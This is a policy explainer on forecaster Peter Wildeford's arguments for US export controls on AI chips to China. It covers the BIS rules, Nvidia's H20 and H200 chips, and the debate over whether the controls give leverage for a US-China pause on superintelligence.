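# Peter Wildeford's case for US export controls on AI chips to China

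## Who is Peter Wildeford, and what do US chip export controls restrict?

Peter Wildeford is a forecaster and AI policy advocate who argues that the United States should keep China from getting advanced AI chips and the means of making them. He regards access to computing power as America's main strategic advantage over China in AI. Wildeford (2025) wrote in *The Power Law* that loosening export controls "would surrender America's technological advantage".

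Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US controls on chips.

### Career and organisations

Wildeford made his name on Metaculus, a website that scores people's probability forecasts once the outcomes are known. According to *Peter Wildeford*, a profile by the AI safety mentoring programme MATS, he is a top-20 forecaster there and worked for five years as a data scientist and software engineer before he went into policy. His own newsletter biography, reproduced in Reletter's directory entry *The Power Law*, puts him in the top 1% of forecasters every year since 2022. He was on Metaculus's board in 2025, so the site is not a wholly independent source on his record, though it computes its scores by formula.

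His forecasting record is evidence that he is good at estimating how likely events are. That is relevant to some parts of the chip debate, such as how many chips Chinese firms will be able to make in a given year, but much less relevant to what the United States should do, which forecasting websites cannot score. Wildeford thinks subject experts are usually better at breaking a problem down, while practised forecasters are usually better at turning the breakdown into a probability.

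Peter Wildeford co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that started publishing in 2023, and was its Chief Advisory Executive in 2025. AI:AM's *Peter Wildeford*, a guest listing for a broadcast on December 17, 2025, still lists him at IAPS. By April 2026 he was Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network, a lobbying organisation, which is the title given in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology*. He probably moved in the first months of 2026.

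In their launch statement, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, IAPS's founders called the research institute nonpartisan and said that it takes no money from for-profit organisations. One of its first teams worked on compute, the computing power used to build and run AI models, and spent its early months studying what the existing US export controls were doing and how to improve them. The team's later work, listed in IAPS's *Compute Policy*, includes a design for verifying a chip's location, a catalogue of evidence on chip smuggling and a memo on the licensing policy of January 2026. One of its researchers came from BIS.

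The institute has consistently wanted tighter rules. In its submission to the government's AI Action Plan, IAPS (2025) blamed "insufficient earlier export controls" for the threat to American leadership. As of November 2026, IAPS's home page, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, includes a memo on closing gaps in the chip rules and their enforcement, and a proposal for dealing with customers who use American chips remotely.

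Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Network, which his other organisation, the AI Policy Institute, describes on its site as "an advocacy and lobbying non-profit". Legis1, which tracks federal lobbying, reports that the network spent $349,000 in the first three quarters of 2025, its first year of lobbying in Washington. It lobbied mostly on preparing for artificial general intelligence, testing advanced models and stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

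Mark Beall, the network's president of government affairs, discussed chips in testimony to a House committee on June 25, 2025. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* (2025), Beall backed the Chip Security Act, which would require controlled chips to carry a means of verifying their location, and the Remote Access Security Act, aimed at Chinese firms that rent American chips through cloud providers. In the transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Beall cites a smuggling estimate from Wildeford's think tank, IAPS, and another think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Wildeford had not yet joined the network, so the testimony is evidence of the organisation's views rather than a statement of his own. By August 2026 he was telling applicants to MATS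 that he led the network's policy development.

Wildeford has published most of his writing about chips in The Power Law, his Substack newsletter. He shares it with two IAPS researchers, Oscar Delaney and Erich Grunewald. Grunewald wrote some of its chip posts, including one in which he argues for paying whistleblowers who report export violations. Wildeford also writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in using quantitative reasoning to do good. In a 2026 comment there, he introduced himself as "someone working on export control policy" and compared chip controls to the limits countries routinely place on exports of fighter jets, nuclear technology and rocket parts.

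### What an AI chip does

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Running the model means multiplying the weights by numbers that represent the user's text and adding up the results, many billions of times. AI chips do this arithmetic in parallel on thousands of small processing units. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips and has them made in Taiwan.

To train a model, a company feeds text or other data through thousands of chips, often for weeks, and adjusts the model's weights a little after each batch. Inference is running the finished model to answer users or do tasks, without changing its weights. Training puts heavy demands on the links between chips because the chips must keep exchanging their adjustments, while inference is more often limited by memory.

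This is because the processor has to fetch the weights from memory before it can multiply anything. If a model's weights fill 80 gigabytes and the chip can move 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory to processor, it can go through the weights 50 times a second. A language model normally needs one full pass for each word or piece of a word it produces, so a single user gets at most 50 pieces a second, however fast the processor is. Operators can partly make up for this by serving many users on each pass, but memory speed still determines much of the cost.

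With slower memory, an expensive processor would spend much of its time waiting for data, so chip designers stack fast memory right beside it. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now part of every advanced AI chip. In *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimates that HBM accounts for roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip.

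US rules have mostly set their limits by processing speed. The measure is total processing performance, which BIS defines as follows:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation, commonly 16 or 8 bits. BIS adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest score.

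The H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, performs about 495 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is halved, so the score stays the same. Multiplying by bit length stops a seller from changing a chip's legal status by quoting its speed at a different precision. The formula does not include memory speed, an omission that Nvidia was able to use.

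### How a control works

Anyone who wants to ship a chip above a set technical threshold to a listed country must apply to BIS for a licence, and BIS publishes in advance how it will treat applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. CSIS points out that most so-called bans on chip sales to China are, in law, presumptions of denial. A presumption of approval puts the burden on officials to justify a refusal, and the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 offered similar terms to data centres in most of the world. BIS can also decide case by case, which lets it change course without rewriting the rule.

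Some controls cover a whole country, while others depend on the buyer or the intended use and are harder to police. BIS keeps an Entity List of firms that need a licence for goods others can buy without one, but this requirement applies only to the companies and subsidiaries that BIS has named. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, which sold its Honor business to a government-backed consortium in 2020. Honor, which BIS never listed, then resumed dealing with American suppliers. BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, according to CSIS, so it relies heavily on sellers to check their own customers.

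Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan and South Korea, so US export controls would achieve little if they covered only goods shipped from the United States. The first Trump administration learned this in 2019, when it put Huawei on the Entity List. Gregory Allen of CSIS told the magazine The Wire China that companies responded by saying their goods were not shipped from the United States.

In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, relies on American machines, so it had to stop making chips for Huawei even though those chips never entered the United States. Under a separate test, a foreign product is usually subject to US rules if American content makes up more than 25% of its value.

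### The rules of October 2022

The Biden administration applied these tools to China as a whole. Several officials who drafted the plan had come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank whose scholars had already proposed controlling chips and chipmaking equipment together. In August 2022 the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell its two best chips, the A100 and the H100, to China. The public rules, issued on October 7, restricted high-performance chips and the machines for making them, with a presumption that licence applications would be denied.

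In *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, Wilkins (2026) quotes the government's stated aim of protecting "US national security and foreign policy interests" and finds it too vague to justify interfering in private trade. According to the Congressional Research Service, the stated intent was more specifically to limit China's access to advanced chips, its ability to produce them and its use of them in AI, partly because Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" directs commercial technology to the armed forces. Three weeks before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the US must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

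CSIS thinks the policy was also meant to spare American companies by letting them keep selling less advanced products to China, which left Nvidia room to design around the limit. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had a processing score of 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia made versions of its two restricted chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800, with the same AI processing speed but links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. Both were legal to sell, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later used the H800 for its language model.

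### The revision of October 2023

BIS meant its second round to close such gaps, and officials called it the "clean-up rule". It dropped the link-speed test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. This covered the A800 and the H800. BIS also added a second measure, performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres), so that a firm couldn't avoid the rule by splitting one powerful processor into several small ones that each stayed under the limit. The revision also applied to the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China.

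The government was divided over where to set the new limit. According to one of The Wire China's sources, the Commerce Department wanted to let Nvidia keep selling a chip similar to the A800, but the White House and three other agencies overruled it.

In November 2023 Nvidia announced another set of chips for China. The most important was the H20, a cut-down H100 with a score of about 2,370 and a performance density of about 2.9. BIS's lower tier of controls began at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more, so the H20 was just under the 2,400 score and the 3.2 density. Nvidia had reduced the processing power that BIS counted and fitted fast memory, which did not count toward the thresholds. This left the H20 poor for training compared with the H100 but well suited to inference. Representative Ritchie Torres later asked, at the hearing where Beall testified, whether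 the controls were properly designed if China could buy chips with more memory bandwidth than the best American ones.

### The additions of December 2024

Until the end of 2024, Chinese firms could also buy large volumes of HBM on its own and put it into chips they designed themselves. Huawei got most of its supply from Samsung. On December 2, 2024, BIS imposed the first country-wide control on this memory. It covers HBM with a bandwidth above 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the memory stack, which in practice means everything newer than HBM2, introduced in 2016. HBM2 can still go to China as long as the seller deals directly with the final user and the user does not put it into AI chips. Three companies dominate the HBM market, and two of them, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. BIS applied the control to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers them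 because both use American machines in their factories.

The rest of the package dealt with chipmaking equipment. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, instead uses older machines to print the same layer several times, a technique called multipatterning, and has made AI chips for Huawei this way. BIS stated in the new rules that many of the equipment restrictions were meant to make multipatterning harder. It also added 140 companies to the Entity List and claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment that contains even one chip produced with American tools. Exports from Japan and the Netherlands are exempt as long as those governments apply equivalent controls.

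CSIS says more bluntly that the memory control is meant to degrade China's AI industry, and thinks a successful cut-off would devastate the country's ambitions. But the control applied only to HBM sold as a component, so at the end of 2024 Nvidia could still ship the H20 to China with a newer generation of HBM already inside it.

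## Why does he want China's access to AI chips restricted?

Wildeford first argues that the controls help the United States compete with China in AI. AI power depends heavily on compute, the United States has much more of it than China, and selling China advanced chips would close the gap. In his 2026 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he writes that easing the controls "does give away the strategic advantage those controls purchased" and that a China with equal compute would be "in a great position to race".

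In the comment, Wildeford also makes the less familiar argument that chip controls could help the United States get China to agree to a mutual pause in developing superintelligence. He worries about such AI, which would far outperform people at almost everything.

### Compute as a strategic resource

Wildeford tends to state the premise about compute briefly. His co-writer Erich Grunewald defended it at length in IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, which The Power Law ran on September 1, 2025. Grunewald argues that compute, like oil, is valuable, concentrated in a few hands, controllable and scarce.

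As evidence that compute is valuable, he cites what companies spend on it and what they gain from it. OpenAI was spending nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. For more than a decade, models trained with more compute have generally done better on tests, although Grunewald concedes that nobody knows whether this will continue. Companies also need chips to run experiments, generate training data and serve their users.

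As evidence of concentration, he cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The supply chain is even more concentrated. Nvidia had an estimated 80–95% of the AI chip market, TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced processors, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A government with influence over these few firms can largely decide who gets chips. As for scarcity, Nvidia's flagship chip cost three times as much as its counterpart five years earlier, after adjusting for inflation.

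DeepSeek seemed to weaken this argument in late 2024, when it matched GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, for roughly a tenth of the training cost. Grunewald answers that developers who find a more efficient method use it to train larger models and serve more people, rather than to build the same model for less money, so they still want every chip they can get. He also rejects the claim by John Villasenor, writing for Brookings, that scarcity fosters innovation. If having less compute were an advantage overall, he says, countries would put tariffs on imported AI chips and companies would sell theirs.

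The result of that test has since become less clear. Beijing can approve imports of American chips selectively, or make approval depend on buying Chinese ones too, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). But a government protecting its own chipmakers would do this even if it wanted as much compute as possible in the long run, so Grunewald's main point still holds.

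In October 2025, the Trump administration was reportedly considering letting China buy the B30A, a chip with half the performance of Nvidia's best at half the price. *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China* (2025), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes analysts who estimated that the United States could end up with anywhere from 31 times as much compute as China to slightly less than China. The outcome would depend on how many chips Nvidia chose to send, so the estimates support Wildeford's worry about large sales much better than a worry about any sale at all.

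Some people who make the compute argument also profit from it. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes executives at Palantir and Scale AI who warned of a contest with China while their companies won large defence contracts. These interests are a reason to check the premise against independent figures such as Epoch AI's, which support it. But those figures show who has the chips, not what advantage the chips will bring. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the common belief in Washington that whoever first builds human-level AI will gain a lasting and perhaps permanent lead.

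### The exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum

Wildeford wrote his comment in reply to a post in *alesziegler's quick takes*. The forum user alesziegler had read Mowshowitz's *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular* and wondered whether the partial lifting of controls might be good for humanity. The post is openly tentative and considers two cases.

If superintelligence might be near, alesziegler wants an immediate international pause and thinks rivalry between the United States and China is probably the biggest obstacle, because each side keeps going for fear that the other will. Stopping requires trust, which hostile measures damage, especially when they concern AI itself. On this view, export controls make sense only for someone who is very confident that American superintelligence would turn out well for humanity and less confident about a Chinese one. alesziegler calls that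 confidence in American superintelligence "wholly unfounded".

If superintelligence is far off, alesziegler's argument is about what alesziegler calls pariah states, such as Russia. Governments usually reserve heavy trade restrictions for these states, and the fear of becoming one discourages other countries from starting wars. In alesziegler's view, AI chips are related to military power only in the way that steel or oil is. By restricting them for China, which was not a pariah, Washington gave countries less reason to avoid becoming one.

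Wildeford replied that "an important precondition for a cooperative pause is leverage". He argued that China will agree to stop only if the alternative is "a race they're losing", and that equal access to compute would remove its reason to sign. He compared this to arms control, where "you disarm as part of the treaty" and don't hand over your weapons beforehand.

He then argued that the controls are "already priced in", meaning that several years of restrictions have already done the main diplomatic damage and that relaxing them now would not lead China to forgive them. Finally, he disputed that chip controls make a country a pariah, because states routinely keep dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, from strategic competitors. His examples included fighter jets and satellite components.

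In response, alesziegler accepted that controls would be sensible leverage if Washington were pressing for a mutual pause, but said that the Biden administration had no such plan when it imposed them and that the Trump administration was even less interested. alesziegler wrote that the United States already has plenty of leverage through its general power, but that the two countries lack trust. Withdrawing a hostile measure would restore some of that trust, alesziegler argued, much as financial markets partly recovered when Trump partly reversed his 2025 tariffs. alesziegler also said that Wildeford had misread the point about pariahs, which was that controls blur the line between pariahs and everyone else, not that they turn China into one.

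That correction is fair, and Wildeford's examples only partly address it. Fighter jets have no civilian market, but the same AI chip can run a shopping assistant or help plan a military operation. Satellite components are more like AI chips in this respect.

His claim about sunk costs has some outside support. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that Beijing expects the United States to cut off chips at any time, and that a temporary easing does not change this expectation. But the sunk-cost argument only supports keeping existing controls. IAPS also wants new ones, and each of those does further diplomatic damage.

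### Competition and superintelligence

Wildeford's two worries usually lead to the same policy. If American developers are well ahead, they can slow down to make a system safe without China overtaking them. Mowshowitz links the two worries explicitly. He expects that if China caught up, both sides would build in "extreme haste and recklessness" and America's negotiating position would get much worse.

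In The Power Law in September 2025, Wildeford told readers that anyone who was not "at least a little doomy about AI" was not paying attention. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast in April 2026, he argued that AI is neither a bubble nor a normal technology. This matters for export controls because Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman think many decisions about chip exports depend on how close superintelligence is, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). If AI were about to plateau, selling more chips would harm the United States less, but progress during 2026 has shown no sign of a plateau.

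The two worries can still support different policies. A US lead over China does not give any single American company time to be careful, because American companies also race each other. Wildeford himself has doubted that the leading AI company has any lead to use for safety. If China offered an equal pause, someone who mainly feared superintelligence would accept and give up the American lead, while someone who mainly feared China would refuse. Wildeford's comment about disarming within the treaty puts him in principle with those who would accept, but he does not say there how much of the lead he would give up.

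### Would a losing rival agree to stop?

A mutual pause requires both governments to prefer it to racing. A US lead makes racing less attractive to China, as Wildeford says, but it also makes racing more attractive to the United States.

A simple example shows how this can go either way. Suppose each government values winning the race at 100, an equal pause at 40, and losing or disaster at 0. Each then values racing at 100 × its chance of winning × its estimate of the chance that the race avoids disaster.

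| US chance of winning | Risk of disaster, as Washington sees it | Risk of disaster, as Beijing sees it | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0% | 20 | 50 | China refuses the pause |
| 80% | 60% | 0% | 32 | 20 | Both accept |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 35 | 35 | Both accept |
| 80% | 30% | 30% | 56 | 14 | The US refuses |

Wildeford's argument works if Washington fears the race much more than Beijing does, because the American lead then makes a pause possible. But if both governments see the same moderate danger, the lead prevents a pause that they would have agreed to as equals. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the argument depends on the American government being frightened enough to stop while it is winning.

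There has been little sign that Washington plans to trade its lead for Chinese concessions. Sullivan's stated aim in 2022 was to keep as large a lead as possible. The Institute for Security and Technology says Washington has still not decided what end state it wants from the controls. That weakens them as leverage, because China has little reason to make a concession unless it knows the concession would get the controls lifted.

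The two sides could also agree on a pause that preserved the American lead. alesziegler doubts that China would sign, because in the Communist Party's official history, foreign powers humiliated a technologically backward China, which must never fall behind again. alesziegler also suggests that nuclear arms treaties became possible only once the Soviet Union had more or less caught up. This roughly fits the record. The two countries first capped their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet build-up, although they had agreed to limit nuclear testing in 1963, when the United States was far ahead. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy but meant to keep its weapons until inspections were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later.

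Grunewald's comparison with oil has a similar problem. He cites the American embargo of 1941 as evidence that controlling a resource brings advantages in war. The embargo did give the United States advantages, but instead of conceding, Japan attacked within months, partly to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia.

China has so far responded to the chip rules with economic measures. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Strategic Stalemates*, describe how it restricted exports of critical minerals, so each country can now hurt the other's chip industry. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen China's drive to acquire AI capability because they deepen the dependence that motivates it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives a different reason to doubt that the controls provide leverage, which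 is that Chinese developers are adapting to the shortage. If so, China would concede little to have the controls lifted.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, partly supports Wildeford's case. It says that China strongly favours arms control for AI, partly because China knows it is behind, but that Beijing intends to cheat, which would make the resulting treaty worthless. The institute supports these claims about Chinese intentions only with analogies to Weimar Germany and the Soviet Union, so neither claim is strong evidence.

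Two governments that both want an agreement may still delay making one. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon argues that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, agreements are easier to enforce but harder to negotiate. A state that cheats has more to lose later, but each state also holds out for better terms because it will live with them for years. If China expects to catch up in chips, it has a reason to hold out.

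Enforcement would also be hard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, with verification as a key part because the two sides don't trust each other. A plan covered in Axios' *First look* (2026) likewise calls for a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Verification could help Wildeford's argument, since the United States could give up its lead in stages as inspectors confirmed that China was complying.

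The American and Chinese governments began to talk about AI in 2026. In *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), Hendrix moderated a discussion in Washington on September 11, about two weeks before Trump and Xi were due to meet. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the US government announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents after the summit. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for AI to stay "always under human control".

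These talks show that chip controls have not made discussion impossible, which counts against the strongest version of alesziegler's worry. It is unclear whether the controls led China to talk, because Washington had loosened them in late 2025 and a supporter of easing could just as easily credit that. Neither government announced a pause, which is the subject of Wildeford's argument.

### Is it wrong to seek the lead at all?

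Some critics object to the goal itself. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post about the B30A wrote that people who want nobody to have AI are probably good, and that people who want everyone to have it equally may be good too. The commenter said that those who want it only for their own side, whether a company or the United States, are "on the side of evil". Another commenter, a European, could not see how China would be more reckless than America already is.

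*Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion from American self-interest. It argues that the push to win would almost certainly end in catastrophe for Americans, even if American superintelligence were certain to be safe and in the right hands. The essay begins by imagining that China, rather than the US, is ahead.

Wildeford's leverage argument is a partial answer, because it treats the lead as something to trade for a pause that would bind both countries. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post gives another answer, that selling chips is hard to undo and would strengthen a government that could decide to race and mobilise the whole country to do it. Neither answer gives Beijing a reason to believe the lead is temporary. Wildeford can sincerely say he would trade it away, but he would not make that decision.

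## What has he said about the diffusion rule, the H20 and later chip sales?

US officials changed their policy on chip exports several times between January 2025 and December 2026. Wildeford publicly criticised the sales of the H20 and the H200. It is hard to find comments from him on most of the other decisions, although IAPS or the AI Policy Network sometimes took a position.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

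The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import American chips could often rent them in a third country or buy them from a reseller there. The administration tried to stop this by requiring licences almost everywhere and dividing the world into three tiers. According to *Trump's AI Gamble*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), allies such as Japan, Australia and the United Kingdom were exempt, while China, Russia and Iran faced the strictest controls. About 150 countries fell in between, including India, Switzerland, Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

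BIS limited each middle-tier country's imports through 2027 to chips with a combined total processing performance of 790 million. An H100 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, so the cap allowed roughly 50,000 of them. Elon Musk's xAI already had twice as many in one data centre in Memphis. Companies that met BIS's security standards could apply to exceed the cap.

Nvidia attacked the rule immediately. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration* (2025) reports that the company called the rule "anti-China" only in appearance and said it "would do nothing to enhance US security" and would weaken American competitiveness. Nvidia had sales to lose, but governments with no stake in its profits also objected. CFR says Gulf states with deep military ties to Washington were furious about being placed in the second tier. The United States was asking friendly countries to limit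 their own AI industries because chips might leak to China, which gave those countries a reason to look for other suppliers.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, and bargained with governments one by one instead. Fortune had suggested in January that Trump might like to use licences this way. The UAE has benefited especially. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* says that a 2026 rule gives the country, on paper, everything it asked for, and treats it better than Saudi Arabia or Israel. The article also blames opaque deals and bureaucratic infighting for repeated delays, so buyers still faced the uncertainty they had disliked under Biden.

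It is hard to find any statement by Wildeford on the Diffusion Rule, either from when BIS issued it or from when Trump dropped it. In its 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, IAPS blamed weak earlier controls for the threat to American leadership. That was the institute's view of the controls in general, so it does not show what Wildeford thought of the rule's country tiers.

### The H20

In early April 2025 the administration seemed ready to let Nvidia keep selling the H20 to China. AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* criticised the idea and quoted Wildeford, who said the chip "provides vastly superior bandwidth and latency than what China can produce domestically". He added that China was far from making such a chip itself and ran its AI on hundreds of thousands of H20s.

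Bandwidth here is the memory speed that limits how fast a chip can run a model, and latency is the delay before the data arrives. The H20 moves about 4,000 gigabytes a second. Huawei's Ascend 910B, the main Chinese alternative at the time, moves about 1,600, so it would take about two and a half times as long to produce each word.

Huawei's newer 910C came much closer to the H20's memory bandwidth, at about 3,200 gigabytes a second, and could do several times as much arithmetic. Wildeford's claim about bandwidth is still sound as he worded it, because he was talking about what China could make by itself. Huawei depended on high-bandwidth memory from Samsung, and China could make very little of that memory in 2025. "Vastly" is too strong if the comparison is with the best chip Huawei had to sell.

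But in mid-April the administration required a licence for the H20. BIS did this with an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a requirement on one company without a new public rule. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had recommended such a letter shortly before. IFP argued that the sales broke an existing rule on chips for Chinese supercomputers, and Nvidia then disclosed that the government had given it the same reason for requiring a licence.

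Leicht does not fully endorse selling the chip, but makes the best case for it in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*. US policy had targeted China's most advanced AI and left its wider economic development alone. Leicht argues that a ban on inference chips would change that, because it would limit how much China can use AI as well as how good its AI can get. Beijing might see this as an attack on its economy and react erratically. A government that believes it is already winning has little reason to take that risk.

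Leicht and Wildeford can agree about the H20's bandwidth and still disagree about whether to sell it. AI Frontiers objected that the sales would let China get much more economic value out of existing technology, but according to Leicht, the United States had been willing to allow exactly that.

One weakness in Leicht's case is that training and inference have become hard to separate. Developers now train models to reason by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Producing those attempts is inference, so a chip that runs models well also helps build better ones. H20s could therefore help China develop the advanced capabilities that even the older, narrower policy tried to hold back.

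His worry about provoking China has better support. The administration reversed itself in July 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* also points to intense lobbying, and notes that Nvidia's rival AMD got permission to resume selling its MI308 chip at the same time.

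On August 6, three weeks after the reversal, Wildeford warned in The Power Law that loosening the restrictions would surrender America's technological advantage. This post is his nearest dated response, but its title is about the Chinese companies Z.ai and Huawei, so it is better evidence of his general position that summer than of a reply to the H20 decision.

Later in August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Wildeford has no readily available comment on the fee. The speakers on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* discuss uses of the chips that would make Americans very uncomfortable, including military work, intelligence and human rights abuses. The fee does nothing to prevent these uses. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, according to IFP, ostensibly to promote Chinese chips.

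### Blackwell and the H200

On August 11, 2025, Trump said he might let China have a chip from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200, with its performance cut by 30% to 50%. IFP calculated that even the weakened chip would have roughly 12 to 17 times the computing power of an H20.

The administration decided in November not to export the B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip. On December 8 Trump announced that China could buy the H200 instead, with a quarter of the money going to the US government. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, supported the aim of having American chips compete with Huawei's in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

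Wildeford opposed the sale. Mowshowitz's post on the H200 quotes him endorsing a set of notes that argued against it because these chips were about two years ahead of what China could make. Trump had promised conditions to protect national security, and Mowshowitz also quotes Wildeford asking what those conditions would be.

The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20, as the formula for total processing performance shows. The H20 can do about 74 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 16-bit numbers, and the H200 about 495 trillion:

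H20: 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

H200: 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840

By this measure, one H200 is equivalent to 6.7 H20s. The H200 is far better for training and for serving many users at once, but only slightly faster at answering a single user, because its memory is only a fifth faster.

BIS set the conditions on January 13, 2026, when it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth limit closed the gap that Nvidia had used to design the H20. The specifications of the main candidates show which chips fall below both limits, though those for the B30A are estimates because Nvidia never released it.

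| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B30A | about 30,000 | 4,000 | No |

AMD's chip fits so closely under both limits that BIS probably chose them to admit it.

The seller also has to show that the exports will not cause a shortage in the United States, and an independent US laboratory has to test the chips. The Chinese buyer must have procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips and must not use them for military purposes. According to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), the government collects its quarter through a 25% import tariff that Trump imposed on the chips. The tariff works as an export fee because the chips pass through the United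 States on their way to China. *Regulations and Implications of Selling Nvidia's H200 Chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a workaround for the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

According to the same post, the main weakness of the conditions is that BIS has no clear way to check what Chinese customers tell it and no clear penalty if they lie. The post also cites an IAPS estimate that the fee would raise $6.5 billion, which is small next to annual federal revenue of roughly $5 trillion.

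BIS also capped exports of a chip to China at half of what its maker sells to American customers. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that this would allow about 890,000 H200s and concludes that they would seriously boost China's most advanced AI. That many H200s have the processing power of nearly 6 million H20s and come to about 18 times the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a country such as Switzerland. The paper's conclusion is the institute's, and Wildeford does not seem to have given his own verdict on the January rule.

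Other analysts were less alarmed. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, argues that Trump could still keep America's edge. One reason for calm is that the compute needed for a leading training run has risen by 4.2 times a year since 2018, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. At that rate, a run would need almost 18 times as much after two years, so a single batch of H200s would soon matter less. This is not very reassuring if the sales continue every year, and CFR itself wants to keep the controls.

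So far China has bought far fewer chips than the cap allows. Within a week of Trump's announcement, Sacks said the Chinese were "rejecting our chips". By May 2026 Washington had approved licences for selected Chinese customers, but Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* reports that Nvidia's forecast still included no revenue from China. The harm IAPS projected depended on large purchases, so it has mostly not happened yet. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that even small shipments are dangerous because the Chinese military may use the chips directly. Wildeford's objection is instead about the overall balance of compute.

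### Smuggling

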